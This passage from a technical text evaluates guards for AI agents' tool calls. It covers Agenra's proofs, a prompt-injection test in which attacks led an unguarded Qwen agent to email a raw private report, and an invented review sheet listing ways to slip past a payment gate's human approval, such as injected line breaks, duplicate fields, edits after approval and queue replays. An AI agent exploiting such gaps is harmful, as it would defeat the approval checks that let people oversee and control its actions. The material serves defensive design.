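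In the main example, an agent has to email Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The policy requires the text to come from a tool called `Sanitize` and the address to come from a particular directory lookup. It also sets a limit of one email in both the user's permissions and a separate list for the application. The core counts the email against both limits before the mail tool runs, and a failed attempt still counts.

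Shivakumar and colleagues prove that, if calls run one at a time, no sequence of them can exceed a limit or use an address that the lookup did not supply. They also prove that the core uses up a one-time approval before the call it covers. These guarantees depend on several things outside the proofs:

- The Python code translates the policy correctly and runs exactly the call that the core checked.
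- Each tool's schema lists everything the tool does.
- The labels on data, such as "public" and "confidential", are correct.
- Each adapter reports which earlier data a call depends on.
- `Sanitize` removes what it should, and the directory gives the right address.

A mistake in any of these can defeat the gate while every proof remains valid. In one test, the schema for a tool that performs several operations at once omitted some of the tool's effects, and the core allowed an undeclared deletion. In another case, the policy originally required only that the email's text be public, so it would have accepted five calls that sent Alice other public text. Adding the rule about `Sanitize` blocked all five.

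The proofs brought no measurable advantage in the tests with live agents. Attacks made an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen send the raw report in 15 of 20 trials. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand.

Proofs may be more useful when someone changes a policy. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. The gate uses the first permission that fits the request. Someone then widens the permission for file B to cover either file.

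| Sequence of deletions | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | B refused, because A used the first permission |
| A, then A again | Second refused | Allowed |

Giving the agent more permission blocks a legitimate task and allows a forbidden one. A reviewer who tested each deletion separately, or only the first sequence in the table, would miss both problems. If Adm(P) is the set of call sequences that a policy P allows, a new policy P′ preserves every old task when:

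```text
Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)
```

Agenra proves that many policy changes preserve the old tasks by matching each use of a permission under the old policy with a possible use under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes as a test. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old tasks and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit to two emails preserves every old task but allows a second email to Alice.

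Agenra can also search every sequence of calls up to a chosen length, using a list of possible tool results. For the report task, a search of up to six steps took less than a second, while one of up to eight took over two and a half minutes. Searches of up to four or five steps found no violation, but the agent could not deliver the report in so few steps. A gate that refuses everything would pass the same test, so a reviewer also needs to check that legitimate tasks succeed.

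### The cost of a larger trusted side

A constructing gate needs trusted code to look up values and build each kind of effect. Agent Step-Up's gateway has about 5,600 lines of Python, plus a 610-line approval page. It comes with 410 test functions, but the code is far from Anderson's ideal of a monitor small enough to test completely. The Tamarin proofs described earlier cover a model of the gateway's protocol, not its code.

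Each new tool adds to the amount of code needed. For the report task, Shivakumar and colleagues needed 79 lines of adapter code and 37 lines of declarations with Agenra, and 70 lines to enforce the same rules with CaMeL's policy engine. The Agenra version was longer but simpler, with 3 branches in the code instead of 13. Neither count includes the gate itself.

A builder can also be wrong. If the worker in the supplier example wrote `124000.00` instead of `1240.00`, it would pay the supplier a hundred times too much. But ordinary tests will probably find such a mistake because it affects ordinary payments, whereas a disagreement between parsers may appear only with input that no honest program sends, as in GnuTLS. This is a good reason to accept more trusted code in exchange for fewer parsers that have to agree. That reason is weaker for rare effects, whose builders get little use, or for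 a simple format with fixed fields, which a small inspecting gate can read reliably.

To test a builder, the reviewer can read its output with the executor's own software and compare every field with the approved effect.

### A review sheet for the supplier gate

This sheet applies the tests to the invented gate from the start of the section. The results are invented too.

| Requirement | Test | Result | Repair |
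|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's bytes never act as instructions | Put a line break in the note | Fail: the bank makes a second payment | Allow only letters, digits and spaces |
| All parsers agree | Send two `supplier` fields | Fail: the manager sees one supplier and the worker pays the other | Parse once, then discard the text |
| The approved effect cannot change | Edit the queued amount after approval | Fail: the worker pays the new amount | Tie the approval to a digest of the finished order |
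| Lookups happen before approval | Change the supplier's account number after approval | Fail: the new account gets the money | Put the account number in the finished order |
| An approval works once | Restore yesterday's queue | Fail: the worker pays again | Send a payment number that the bank accepts only once |
| Different payments look different | Add two suppliers with the same name | Fail: the screens are identical | Show the account number |
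| The log is accurate | Compare it with a recording of the payment file | Fail: the extra payment is missing | Log the lines that the bank receives |
| Limits hold over time | Request five payments of 1,900 euros in a day | Fail: the gate accepts all five | Add a daily limit |
| The agent cannot approve | Try to register a new approver from the agent's account | Pass | None |
| Only the worker can pay | Look for the bank's access key wherever the agent can read | Pass | None |
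| Ordinary payments work | Repeat last month's payments and read the file with the bank's software | Pass | None |

Several of the failures occur because the worker rereads the agent's text after the manager has approved. Approving and sending one finished order would prevent the wrong payments caused by a second `supplier` field, an edited amount or a new account number. It would not prevent a second payment after someone restores the queue, because the restored queue holds a valid order and a valid approval. Only the bank still has a record of the first payment, so the bank has to refuse the repeat.
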